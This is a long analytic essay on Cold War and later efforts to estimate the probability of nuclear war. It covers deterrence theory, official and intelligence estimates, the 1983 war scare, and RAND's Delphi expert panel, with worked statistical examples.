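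The formula assumes that leaders care only about their own side's average losses. Most would surely not kill millions of people on odds only slightly better than even, and they could look for more information instead of choosing at once. American Heritage reports that whenever policymakers considered applying the strategists' theories in a real crisis, they backed away because the uncertainties were too great. If so, the actual threshold was higher than the formula implies, though nobody knows by how much.

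To get a probability of war, an analyst would also need to know how often serious alarms occur and how frightened leaders become. Suppose, again inventing the figures, that fear passes a threshold of 0.4 in one serious alarm out of 20, and a threshold of 0.8 in one out of 500. The chance of war in a decade would then be:

| Threshold (a/b) | One serious alarm in the decade | Ten serious alarms in the decade |
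|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 2% |

Raising the threshold makes war less likely in both columns, and it would do so with any other plausible inputs. Strategists could know this without anyone having fought a nuclear war. But the figures in the table range from 0.2% to 40%, and the theory doesn't show which is closest to the truth. False-alarm records like NORAD's could supply only one of the missing inputs.

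When a policy has two opposing effects, it is uncertain even whether the risk rises or falls. Suppose that keeping bombers in the air raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 but also raises the number of serious alarms from one to ten. If fear passes the higher threshold in one alarm out of 500, the risk over the decade falls from 5% to 2%, as Schelling hoped. If it does so in one alarm out of 100, the risk rises to about 10%. Schelling was right that more accidents need not increase the danger, but he could not show that the danger would fall.

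The strategists could often make decisions without estimating a probability. Enthoven recalled that in the early 1960s McNamara paid for an extra Minuteman missile factory that the Pentagon expected never to use, in case the Soviet force grew faster than predicted. This was sensible insurance and cheaper than building the missiles, but McNamara still had to judge that the danger was large enough to justify the factory.

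### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

In "The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better" (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the logic of deterrence to argue that a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make peace more secure, a conclusion many people found alarming. He argued that governments become more careful as the damage they expect from war becomes greater and more certain, and that nuclear weapons make it both. He thought a new nuclear state would need only a small force, because no attacker could be sure of destroying every bomb.

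Waltz agreed with Wohlstetter that deterrence depends on weapons that survive, but he thought survival was easy to arrange. Wohlstetter thought it was hard even for the United States, and he had argued against the spread of small national nuclear forces twenty years earlier. Neither could settle the question by thinking about incentives, since the answer depends partly on how competently particular armed forces would hide and guard their weapons. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, later argued against Waltz that military organisations have their own habits and interests and may not build the safe, survivable forces that deterrence requires.

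The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito reached a more qualified conclusion in "Nuclear Proliferation and the Probability of Nuclear War". They argued that an additional nuclear state could, under some conditions, reduce the probability of nuclear war. More states able to retaliate could restrain a deliberate attacker, but they would also create more opportunities for accidents. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

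That is hard to judge because each new nuclear state adds several possible pairs of enemies. Five states make ten pairs, and ten states make 45. The additional danger might be small if each new pair were as stable as Waltz expected, but it could grow much faster than the number of states if each had even a slight chance of a fatal misunderstanding. Theorists who all reasoned from incentives could therefore disagree about whether the spread of nuclear weapons was good or bad, a more basic question than the size of the risk.

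### Three critics and the replies

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who ran experiments in game theory at the University of Michigan, understood the technique he was criticising. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategists who calculated risks needed probabilities they could not have. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of thousands of houses, but no such records exist for nuclear war. He also objected on moral grounds that a person trained to see the other side as an opponent to outmanoeuvre would stop considering whether the two could trust each other, or whether some acts were simply wrong.

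Wohlstetter answered such criticism in an essay of the same year, "Sin and Games in America". He argued that the critics had greatly exaggerated how much strategists relied on game theory. His own work on bomber bases had used data on distances, costs and the effects of bombs. Schelling could add that his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) was largely about the interests that enemies share, beginning with avoiding a war that would ruin both. These are good replies to the charge that strategists treated the Cold War as a game in which one side's gain was always the other's loss, but they don't answer the point about probability. The strategists could avoid that criticism only by not claiming to know how likely war was, and in their best work they made no such claim.

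Philip Green's *Deadly Logic* (1966) expanded his criticisms in *Dissent* into an attack on the theory of deterrence itself. Green argued that the theorists assumed governments would respond rationally to threats, and then presented political and moral choices as if they were technical results. In *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023), Scoblic similarly complains that arguments about deterrence are often deductions from assumptions that nobody has been able to test. He quotes a RAND report from the late 1980s that described the American debate as close to theology because its claims were "untested and untestable".

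Enthoven answered that governments had to choose weapons anyway, and that hidden assumptions were worse than stated ones. He told American Heritage that his office got its analysts access to the raw intelligence and tried to state the uncertainties explicitly. This is a strong defence of using analysis to choose between a bomber and a submarine. It is weaker when the assumption is about how an enemy government will behave, because stating it clearly doesn't make it any better supported.

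Kahn had a bolder answer to the lack of evidence. Christianity Today's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) quotes his dry remark that there was "a dearth of people with relevant practical experience" of thermonuclear war. As a substitute, he proposed scenarios, detailed stories of how a war might begin and unfold, which he called "ersatz experience". A good scenario can reveal a danger that planners have missed, as *Red Alert* did for Schelling, though Schelling himself observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. But scenarios, however many are written, are not evidence of how often a real war would happen.

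Kenneth Boulding was an economist who helped found the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, where Schelling served on the editorial board. He argued that deterrence could not be stable forever. If the weapons had no chance of going off, they would not frighten anyone, so deterrence needs some probability of nuclear war. Even a small probability, repeated for long enough, makes a war almost certain.

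Schelling's work provides an answer to Boulding's claim that deterrence requires a standing risk. To deter an invasion, a government needs its enemy to believe that invading would probably, or at least might, lead to war. It does not need any particular chance of war in a year when nobody invades. The chance of nuclear war could be 20% after an invasion but one in 10,000 in a quiet year. The risk remains, however, because leaders sometimes misjudge what they can get away with and alarms happen in quiet years too.

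Boulding's conclusion also assumes that the risk never falls, and without an estimate of that risk, he could not tell how soon a war would come. If the risk were one in 10,000 a year, the cumulative chance of war would take nearly 7,000 years to reach 50%.

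## Military planners, civil defence officials and intelligence analysts

Some officials did estimate the yearly risk that Boulding left open. They also had war plans, agents' reports and daily experience of running the forces, which outsiders lacked. *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (Kaufman, Paine and colleagues, 2012), a history of official forecasting named after Enthoven's retort, describes how the United States invested heavily after 1945 in intelligence estimates, scenarios, simulations and technology forecasts, but spent very little on official history by comparison. Yet few of the forecasts now public give a probability of nuclear war.

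*War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, an anonymous compilation (ajj, 2022), lists several that do, with page references to the original documents. The figures below are taken secondhand from that list. The last column applies the cumulative probability formula to the years from 1949 to 1991, only for comparison.

| Date | Annual probability | Whose figure, according to ajj | At least once in 42 years |
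|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 10% | Jack Hirshleifer, RAND | 99% |
| Early 1960s | 1% | Consensus at RAND | 34% |
| 1970 | 0.5% (median), 1% (mean) | Joint Chiefs of Staff | 19%, 34% |
| 1970 | 1% (median), 2% (mean) | Office of Civil Defense | 34%, 57% |
| 1983 | 0.1% or less | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 4% or less |

Different people produced the figures in the table for different purposes, and it is doubtful whether all of them were estimates. The hundredfold drop over thirty years may therefore not mean that the danger fell by that much.

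Hirshleifer was an economist who also wrote about how a country might recover from a nuclear war. He expected a period of privation but thought history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery (Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*). The 10% comes from his 1953 article "War Damage Insurance". Anyone who proposes such insurance needs a probability, because a fair premium is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose that war has a 10% chance of starting each year and would have a one in five chance of destroying a factory in a target city. The fair premium on a million-dollar factory is then $20,000 a year. In a small town where the chance of destruction is one in 50, it is $2,000, which gives the owner a reason to build there. The premiums would still differ by a factor of ten if the chance of war were 1%, so an economist could use 10% to illustrate the scheme without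 believing it.

ajj calls the figure RAND's estimate, but gives no evidence that Hirshleifer derived it from anything or that RAND endorsed it. It may have been only an assumption. Insurance against war damage would presumably also cover conventional bombing, in which case the event is broader than nuclear war.

The figures for 1970 look more like real judgments. Jack Greene reported them in 1972 in *The Case for Civil Defense*, which he wrote for the Office of Civil Defense, and ajj links the Joint Chiefs' figures to a study known as PONAST II. In both groups the mean is twice the median, so a few people must have given much higher answers than the rest. For example, if five people answered 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 3.5%, the median would be 0.5% and the mean 1%. Someone who thought each of the five equally likely to be right should use the mean, which depends mostly on the highest answer.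 ajj doesn't say how many people answered or how they defined war.

The figure of 1% appears three times in the table, but these estimates would not be independent if the officials had heard it from each other or from RAND. The figure was also common outside government. *Economics of Catastrophes*, a paper on how societies handle rare disasters, reports that many opinion leaders put the chance of a war killing tens of millions at around 1% a year, while many experts on nuclear weapons thought the danger much smaller. One in a hundred is the sort of round number people choose when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

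FEMA's figure of "one in 1,000 or less" may be the lowest category on a rating scale rather than a specific estimate for nuclear war. ajj takes the figure from FEMA's 1983 planning guidance and also cites a page of definitions, which suggests such a scale. According to the *OEM Hazard Analysis Methodology*, a guide from Oregon's emergency management office, FEMA did devise a method around 1983 that scores each local hazard from 24 to 240, partly on its probability. Nobody seems to have confirmed that the nuclear figure came from this method. If it did, the officials had judged only that nuclear attack was among the rarest hazards.

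Hellman argues that an estimate can help even if it is accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred, and gives one in 100 million a year as an example of how low the risk might conceivably be. Every figure in the table is at least 500,000 times higher than that, except FEMA's, which has no lower limit.

### What civil defence officials had at stake

The Office of Civil Defense's median and mean estimates of the risk were both twice those of the Joint Chiefs. An obvious explanation is that civil defence officials needed the danger to be real to justify building shelters, while the Joint Chiefs could defend their budget by arguing that their forces kept the danger low. But people who already feared a war may have been more likely to join the civil defence office, or the two groups may have answered different questions.

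The Office of Civil Defense was certainly in a weak position. *Our Missing Shield*, a history of American civil defence, traces the mission through four agencies between 1950 and 1979, when FEMA became the fifth. The office was one of the four, and in 1964 it moved from the Secretary of Defense to the Army. That year it was also trying to persuade Congress to pay for fallout shelters for the whole population.

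The office's contractors tied the case for shelters to the likelihood of war. *Alternative Civil Defense Programs and Postures* (Brown, 1964) set out six programmes, costing from $200 million a year, roughly the existing effort, to as much as $100 billion a year for a network of underground homes and workplaces. William Brown worked at the Hudson Institute, which Herman Kahn had helped found after leaving RAND. (A different Brown ran the forecasting test described earlier.) The cheapest programme suited a world in which people judged the likelihood of war to be "extremely small". A programme costing $1 billion a year, similar to the one before Congress, suited a world in which war was merely unlikely. Brown gave no numerical probability for either case, although the two programmes differed by about $800 million a year.

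He was much more precise about the consequences. Using a RAND war game, he calculated the deaths in 13 imaginary wars under seven levels of protection. The attacks on population centres ranged from a few hundred to more than 14,000 megatons. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also reviewed ten years of civil defence work and concluded that the civil defence office had built a substantial capacity to save lives. Neither he nor the GAO had to judge whether a war would happen to do this work.

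The exact probability of war may have mattered less than the choice of programmes implies. Brown thought the $1 billion programme could prevent several tens of millions of deaths in almost any large war. Suppose it would save 30 million people, take five years and $5 billion to build, and provide shelters that last another twenty years. If the risk of war is 1% a year, there is an 18% chance of needing the shelters, and each life saved costs about $900 on average. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the cost rises to about $8,400, which still seems cheap. Sceptics had more reason to question the figure of 30 million than the probability of war. Brown warned that heavy attacks on cities might kill about half the population even with this programme, unless emergency measures during the crisis worked. It also follows from Schelling's argument that shelters might make striking first more tempting.

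Analysts with a stake in the answer did not always give high estimates. A year later, Brown, Gastil and colleagues (1965), including Kahn, told the same office in *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* that the threat of a deliberate, large-scale Soviet attack had become "very small indeed". They expected the United States to have at least 1,500 protected missiles in silos and submarines after about 1967. In most war games, the player acting for the Soviet Union did not attack these missiles, because he would have used up more missiles than he destroyed. They also thought Soviet leaders were cautious whenever the risks became large, though they acknowledged that those leaders might have failed to see how large the risks were when they put missiles in Cuba.

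They nonetheless recommended more civil defence. They thought the least unlikely danger was a small attack growing out of an intense crisis, which was also the easiest to prepare for and the one planners had most neglected. This argument is sensible and may be correct, but it meant the office could accept a much lower estimate of the main threat without losing its mission. A client has little reason to object to such advice, so the advice is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears.

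FEMA had a similar interest twenty years later. In *The Emergency Program Manager*, a course for local officials, it conceded that natural disasters might seem more pressing than a nuclear attack, but reminded them that their equipment, and perhaps their funding, came from the national commitment to civil defence. If FEMA did put nuclear attack in its lowest category of probability, it did so against its own interest. That rating need not have threatened its budget, however, since an extremely destructive event can justify spending even when it is very improbable.

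### The year of maximum danger

Military planners usually began with what an enemy could do. In April 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, a group of State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze wrote NSC 68, a secret paper for President Truman that called for a large military build-up. NSC 68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, and judged that 100 bombs delivered on American targets would seriously damage the country. Planners came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger", when Soviet forces would be strong enough for a surprise attack and American defences might not yet be ready.

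Such a date is useful for deciding how quickly to build weapons, but it does not give a probability of war. An attack requires a government to have the means and then decide to use them:

P(attack) = P(able to attack) × P(decides to attack, if able)

If planners were 90% sure that the Soviet Union would be able to attack in 1954, and there was a 1% chance that an able Soviet government would decide to do it, the chance of an attack that year would be about 1%. If the chance of that decision were 20%, the chance of an attack would be 18%. Nitze's group had evidence about Soviet bomb production, which bears only on whether the Soviet Union would be able to attack. They inferred how likely it was to decide to attack largely from their view that Soviet leaders wanted to dominate the world. No attack came, but the forecast of capability was fairly good. By later estimates, the Soviet stockpile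 in 1954 was about 150 weapons, though few Soviet bombers could reach the United States and return.

The date also kept changing. After the Korean War began in June 1950, planners brought the deadline for the build-up forward to 1952. In 1953 President Eisenhower abandoned the idea of a fixed year, preferring forces that the country could afford indefinitely. In 1957 a committee of outside advisers under H. Rowan Gaither warned him that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. These dates are hard to score as predictions, even of vulnerability, because each was a warning about what would happen under existing programmes, and a government that took the warning seriously would change those programmes.

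Institutional interests also affected estimates of capability. In 1960 the American intelligence agencies estimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have by the middle of 1961. Air Force intelligence expected about 200, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the other two services were competing with it for money. In September 1961, after new satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies agreed on 10 to 25 launchers. All the forecasts had been too high, but the Air Force's was the highest and the Army and Navy's the lowest, as their interests would suggest.

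Satellite photographs settled that dispute within about a year, but they could not resolve the argument about Soviet intentions. Officials with access to secret information still disagreed about those. McNamara and James Schlesinger, a later Secretary of Defense, disagreed about the danger, and Hellman presents his method as a way to decide which of them was right.

The officers knew a great deal about their own forces. An officer who had kept bombers ready for years could say how many would take off on a given morning, which is important to whether a threat to retaliate will work, but this experience gave him no special insight into the mind of a Soviet leader. In *JSOP-70*, a secret plan for the early 1970s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the results of analytical studies depended heavily on the assumptions and that nobody could convert those results directly into numbers of weapons,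 so they had set the numbers by "military judgment". Enthoven would have asked them to state the assumptions behind that judgment too.

### What "serious possibility" meant

Intelligence analysts were supposed to provide that insight, and they mostly used words rather than numbers. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined the CIA in 1950 and ran its Office of National Estimates for most of the next two decades, learned early how little those words conveyed. In March 1951 his colleagues issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year was a "serious possibility".

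A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an invasion, although they had discussed the wording and all agreed to it.

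Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", where he proposed giving common phrases fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. Many of his colleagues resisted. Kent called them poets and himself a mathematician. His scale did not become standard in his time.

Kent's discovery makes it harder to infer what officials believed from their official statements. When the Hudson analysts called the threat "very small indeed", one reader might have taken this to mean 1% a year and another 0.01%. Experts who appear to agree can also disagree as widely as the members of Kent's board did, and nobody will notice unless somebody asks them for numbers.

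Kent's scale was too coarse to express the risk of nuclear war. Its phrase for the least likely events short of the impossible covered roughly 2% to 12%. Most of the official figures for the annual risk of war are below that range, so an analyst using Kent's words could not have distinguished 1% from 0.1%. Numbers would have solved that problem, but they would not have made the analysts better informed. Kent's first answer of 65% was clear, but nothing suggests that it was closer to the truth than the colleague's 20%. The absence of an invasion doesn't prove Kent wrong, since an event with a 65% probability fails to happen about one time in three.

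### The war scare of 1983

Analysts faced their hardest test in the early 1980s, when they had to judge whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told its officers that the United States might be preparing a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to look for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual blood drives.

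Much of what is known about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. He recalled that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent in the observations Moscow had asked for. Reporting an innocent explanation, such as lights being on for the cleaners, did nothing for an officer's career. The officers' superiors then had more reports of suspicious activity, which seemed to justify the programme.

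The KGB also used a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers that reviewed the episode in 1990, reported that the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political information. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of at least 60, and preferably 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The KGB repeated the mistake behind the year of maximum danger by treating a comparison of the two countries' strength as a measure of whether one would attack the other.

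In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came soon after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and just before the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany. During the exercise Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for the American air forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising their alert level in response.

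In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on recent Soviet activity. They strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. They saw the Soviet talk of war mainly as propaganda, intended partly to turn Western Europeans against the new missiles, and saw ordinary military reasons for much of the activity.

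The advisory board thought this was far too confident. It had later information, including a letter Perroots wrote in 1989 because the affair still troubled him. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had probably been genuinely afraid, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without realising it. It also criticised the analysts for settling on one explanation when the evidence allowed another. Fritz Ermarth, who had overseen the 1984 estimate, later defended it, arguing that the agencies knew a good deal about how the Soviet Union would prepare for war and had not seen most of those preparations.

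Ermarth's defence is reasonable as an argument that the Soviet Union was not about to attack. It is less persuasive about whether Soviet leaders were frightened, because frightened leaders might have avoided visible preparations for fear of provoking an attack. The board's complaint about confidence holds even if the estimate was right. If the analysts had written that there was a 20% chance the fear was genuine, a president could have decided that reassuring the Soviet leaders was worthwhile. Reagan came close to this on his own when he wrote in his diary, soon after the exercise, that they were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it.

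Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. Nate Jones, who campaigned for the release of the board's report and published a book on the exercise in 2016, considers the danger real. Simon Miles, in his 2020 article "The War Scare That Wasn't", used records from the Soviet Union's allies to argue that RYaN was still being built in 1983 and that the exercise did not alarm Soviet leaders. American documents released in 2021 gave more detail about the alert of Soviet aircraft, including preparations to use nuclear weapons. They strengthen the case that some commanders took the exercise seriously, but a commander might also order such an alert as a routine precaution.

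The intelligence agencies were therefore trying to work out within months how frightened Soviet leaders were, a question that scholars have been unable to settle in forty years with access to several governments' archives. Even a precise answer would have covered only part of the risk, because the agencies would still have had to judge what those leaders might do in response. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill in hospital during Able Archer and died three months later.

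## Panels of experts asked for a number

Sherman Kent learned how much his colleagues disagreed only because he asked each of them afterwards for odds. RAND turned this into a procedure. In 1963 Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a consultant, began asking specialists what would happen over the next fifty years in six fields, including war. Helmer, under the name Helmer-Hirschberg, had earlier wanted to test RAND's staff on their predictions. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued only that, until there was a proper theory, collecting the intuitions of recognised experts systematically was better than relying on casual guesses, since governments already made plans for decades ahead on the basis of somebody's intuition.

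### The Delphi study

They used RAND's Delphi technique, an early form of expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from specialists). The experts in a Delphi study never meet, because people on a committee tend to follow the most eminent or persuasive member and dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Each expert answers a questionnaire separately, reads an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and then answers again. The organisers also ask those who disagree with the majority for their reasons, and pass these on to the rest of the panel.

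Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the respondents worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 were outsiders. There were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, 9 social scientists, 5 writers, 4 operations analysts and one military officer. Each of the six panels received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

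Gordon and Helmer did not publish a list of the war panel's members. Their appendix names 31 of the outsiders but doesn't sort them by panel. Ithiel de Sola Pool and Harold Guetzkow, who both studied international politics, seem likely members. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke are also on the list and could have joined, because everyone received all six questionnaires, and anyone who volunteered answers to another panel's questions counted as a member of that panel from then on.

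The war panel's membership also changed a great deal. Its members returned 18, 12, 13 and 17 questionnaires in the four rounds. These counts and the participation rates in the appendix imply that 32 people served on the panel at some point. Only six of them answered every round, and 17 answered just one.

The panel estimated the probability of "another major war" within 10 years and within 25 years, first in June 1963 and again in January 1964. The 10-year median was 10% both times, and Gordon and Helmer's summary gives a 25-year median of 25%. These correspond to annual probabilities of 1.05% and 1.14%, so the panel seems to have expected a fairly steady risk of about 1.1% a year.

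The word "nuclear" did not appear in the question. Gordon and Helmer later described the event as a third world war, writing that there was an 80 to 85% probability of reaching 1984 without one. Most people in 1963 would have expected such a war to become nuclear, but a respondent who answered 10% and thought half of all major wars would stay conventional was giving nuclear war a probability of only 5%.

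The panel was more optimistic in January than in June, although the ten-year median did not move. The middle half of the answers shifted clearly downwards. Of the people who answered both times, nobody raised the ten-year estimate, and the typical reduction was a fifth, such as from 10% to 8%. Gordon and Helmer thought that events in the intervening months had probably caused this. The partial test ban, which the superpowers signed in August 1963, is an obvious candidate. But the panel had also spent those months discussing how to prevent a war, which may have made war seem more preventable.

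The panel also judged how a major war would be most likely to start. The last column below shows each share multiplied by the ten-year median. These figures are only a rough guide because the shares are averages.

| How the war would start | Share of the probability | Rough chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45% | 4.5% |
| Growth of a minor war already under way | 37% | 3.7% |
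| Inadvertence | 11% | 1.1% |
| Surprise attack with no obvious crisis | 7% | 0.7% |

Escalation accounts for 82% of the total. The surprise attack that Wohlstetter and many of the planners had worried about comes last, at less than 0.1% a year. The panel may have thought this danger small because the United States had by then protected its forces. If so, the low figure does not show that Wohlstetter was wrong to worry. The accidents Snow warned of would presumably come under inadvertence, along with false alarms.

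The panel then proposed 42 ways to make war less likely. Those it rated most desirable included stronger conventional forces in the West, more secure command systems, and weapons on both sides that could survive an attack but could not carry out a surprise one. If governments vigorously pursued the measures each respondent favoured, the panel's median estimate of the ten-year probability would fall by 75%, but the typical respondent expected a fall of 25%. Such differences are normal in a small group, where one person's answer can change the median a lot. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 10%, 12% and 20%, and the middle one switches from 10% to 2.5%. The median falls by 75%, although the other four answers have not changed. The panel's headline figure of 10% could also have depended on one or two people.

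One respondent objected that a published forecast may change the future it describes. Gordon and Helmer answered with some simple mathematics. Let f(x) be the probability of a war after the panel announces that the probability is x. A forecast is consistent if announcing it does not make it false:

f(x₀) = x₀

For example, suppose the chance of war would be 20% without any announcement, and announcing x frightens governments into reducing it to 0.2 × (1 − x). Then x₀ is about 17%, because announcing 17% produces a risk of 17%. Forecasting a war that people might act to prevent is therefore not logically circular. In practice, however, nobody knows f, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that a respondent might be tempted to choose a number for its political effect.

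### How a panel comes to agree

Gordon and Helmer regarded convergence as a sign that the method was working. When they repeated questions to the panels on science, automation, space and weapons, the range covered by the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Later RAND experiments with factual questions gave this view some support. Feedback made the group's estimates more accurate, and groups whose answers were widely spread tended to have larger errors. But feedback can improve accuracy on factual questions if some members know more than others and the rest move towards them. It is much less clear how feedback would make a panel's estimates about a future war more accurate.

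Critics of the method thought much of the agreement was artificial. *Delphi Critique*, a review of the many later Delphi studies, attributed it to "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and found that in most cases the opinions of experts and laymen were indistinguishable. Daye (2018), a history of the technique, concludes that in the form of Delphi now most common, the convergence of answers does not justify talk of a consensus. Gordon and Helmer had themselves admitted that the feedback exerted a mild "anonymous social pressure". They also regretted not pressing dissenters harder for their reasons or letting the panel criticise those reasons. One of their respondents said he would rather have one expert's opinion than a version diluted by a crowd of incompetent guessers.

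Changes in wording can also bring answers together. The science panel estimated when people would commonly use drugs to alter their personalities, and its median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 over three rounds. The middle half of the final answers fell between 1980 and 2000. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer had rewritten the question to specify non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol, and the panel's membership had partly changed. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the clearer wording had narrowed the range, but were less sure that it had moved the median. A reader who saw only the final round would think that the experts could date the change fairly precisely, although their median had moved by 67 years in a few months.

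Vague wording can also hide disagreement, as it did among Kent's colleagues. Two members of the war panel might both have answered 10%, one meaning a conventional war in Europe and the other an all-out nuclear exchange.

RAND staff and consultants made up just over half of the Delphi respondents, and 1% a year was reportedly the consensus at RAND in the early 1960s, so the panel's 1.1% does little to confirm that figure. The measures the panel most favoured were also close to what RAND strategists had been recommending for years. Even the outsiders had probably read some of the same articles. If those articles were mistaken about Soviet intentions, most of the panel would be mistaken in the same direction, and further rounds of questions would not reveal the error.

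A standard result in statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate, and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging their answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 17 experts count as 17. If ρ is 0.5, which seems possible for people who share colleagues and reading, 17 experts count as about 1.9, and even a thousand would count as slightly less than two. A panel can therefore be large, unanimous and poorly informed. Its agreement still shows that a view is common among the kind of people the organisers chose, which is useful to know, particularly if those people advise governments.

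### Five arms-control experts in Cambridge

In December 1974 five members of a Harvard and MIT seminar on arms control made a gloomier forecast, this time explicitly about nuclear war. Burns reported in Harvard's student newspaper (*Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*) that they thought one likely within 25 years unless the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned the arms race and promoted non-proliferation worldwide. In November 1975 *Harvard Magazine* published a symposium by five experts. According to *Time*, they judged that "some nuclear wars" were likely before the end of the century.

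The five in the magazine were Thomas Schelling; Paul Doty, a biochemist; Richard Garwin, a physicist; George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project; and George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Scientists and a leading strategist had reached the same conclusion, about a decade after Wohlstetter argued that scientists had no special competence in strategy.

Their main reason seems to have been the spread of nuclear weapons. Schelling predicted that by 1999 the world would control them no better than the United States then controlled cheap handguns, heroin or pornography. India had tested a nuclear device seven months before the forum, which presumably made the comparison more persuasive. The speakers also blamed the superpowers. Burns reports that Schelling told the audience arms control could begin if the two countries were willing to give up their own weapons,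 but that this "appetite or addiction" might take 25 years to disappear. Rathjens worried about the example the American military-industrial complex was setting.

The five were probably thinking mainly of limited wars, some of them between new nuclear states. Time's summary refers to "wars" in the plural, and a second war would have been unlikely after an all-out exchange between the superpowers. Schelling's part in this forecast is consistent with his insistence in 1960 that decisions cause wars and accidents do not, because if more governments have nuclear weapons, more governments are in a position to make such a decision. A few years later, Waltz thought the spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer.

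These two news reports are the only sources used here for the forecast, and "likely" could mean a range of probabilities. If it meant just over 50% in 25 years, the annual probability was about 2.7%. If it meant 75%, Kent's value for "probable", the annual probability was about 5.4%. Both are well above the Delphi panel's 1.1%, but that does not show that experts had become more pessimistic since 1964, because the two forecasts covered different events. The Delphi panel's forecast included a conventional war between the superpowers, which the Cambridge group's did not, and probably excluded a nuclear war between two small countries, which the Cambridge group would have counted. The Cambridge forecast also applied only if the superpowers failed to change course.

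These five people knew a great deal about weapons and arms control, and none of them was reassured by the thirty years since 1945. But they belonged to the same seminar and had presumably discussed the question together, so their agreement should count for considerably less than that of five independent judges. The forecast also supported the cause they worked for. Fear of war may have drawn them to that work, as with the civil defence officials, but an arms-control seminar was in any case unlikely to contain many people who thought the danger small.

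### Panels since the Cold War

In 2005 the office of Richard Lugar, a US senator who had worked to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, published a survey in which respondents estimated the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. According to Scouras, the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The survey report emphasised the mean, 29%, which is about 3.4% a year, but did not mention the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, which was about 26 percentage points.

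Scouras concludes that most of the experts must have been wrong, since their answers differed and there is only one true probability. He blames the survey's design for some of the spread. The organisers did not control for common biases or publish the experts' assumptions and reasoning. An odd cluster of answers between 50 and 59% may have come from people who used 50% to mean that they had no idea. Scholars and campaigners nevertheless cited the 29% as if it were a finding about nuclear attacks. A second round with feedback would probably have narrowed the range and made the mean look more authoritative without teaching anyone anything new about the danger.

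Later panels also included superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the 169 participants gave forecasts on nuclear catastrophe and human extinction. They also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030, deadlines close enough for them to see the result.

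The institute's 2024 study dealt only with nuclear risk. The institute surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters twice, a month apart, first on how a nuclear catastrophe might happen and then on policies to prevent one. Open Nuclear Network (2024) calls it the largest systematic survey of specialists on nuclear risk. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, which partly answers Scouras's complaint about missing reasons. An account of such a survey from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes this kind of forecasting as a complement to formal models and war games, which also have limitations.

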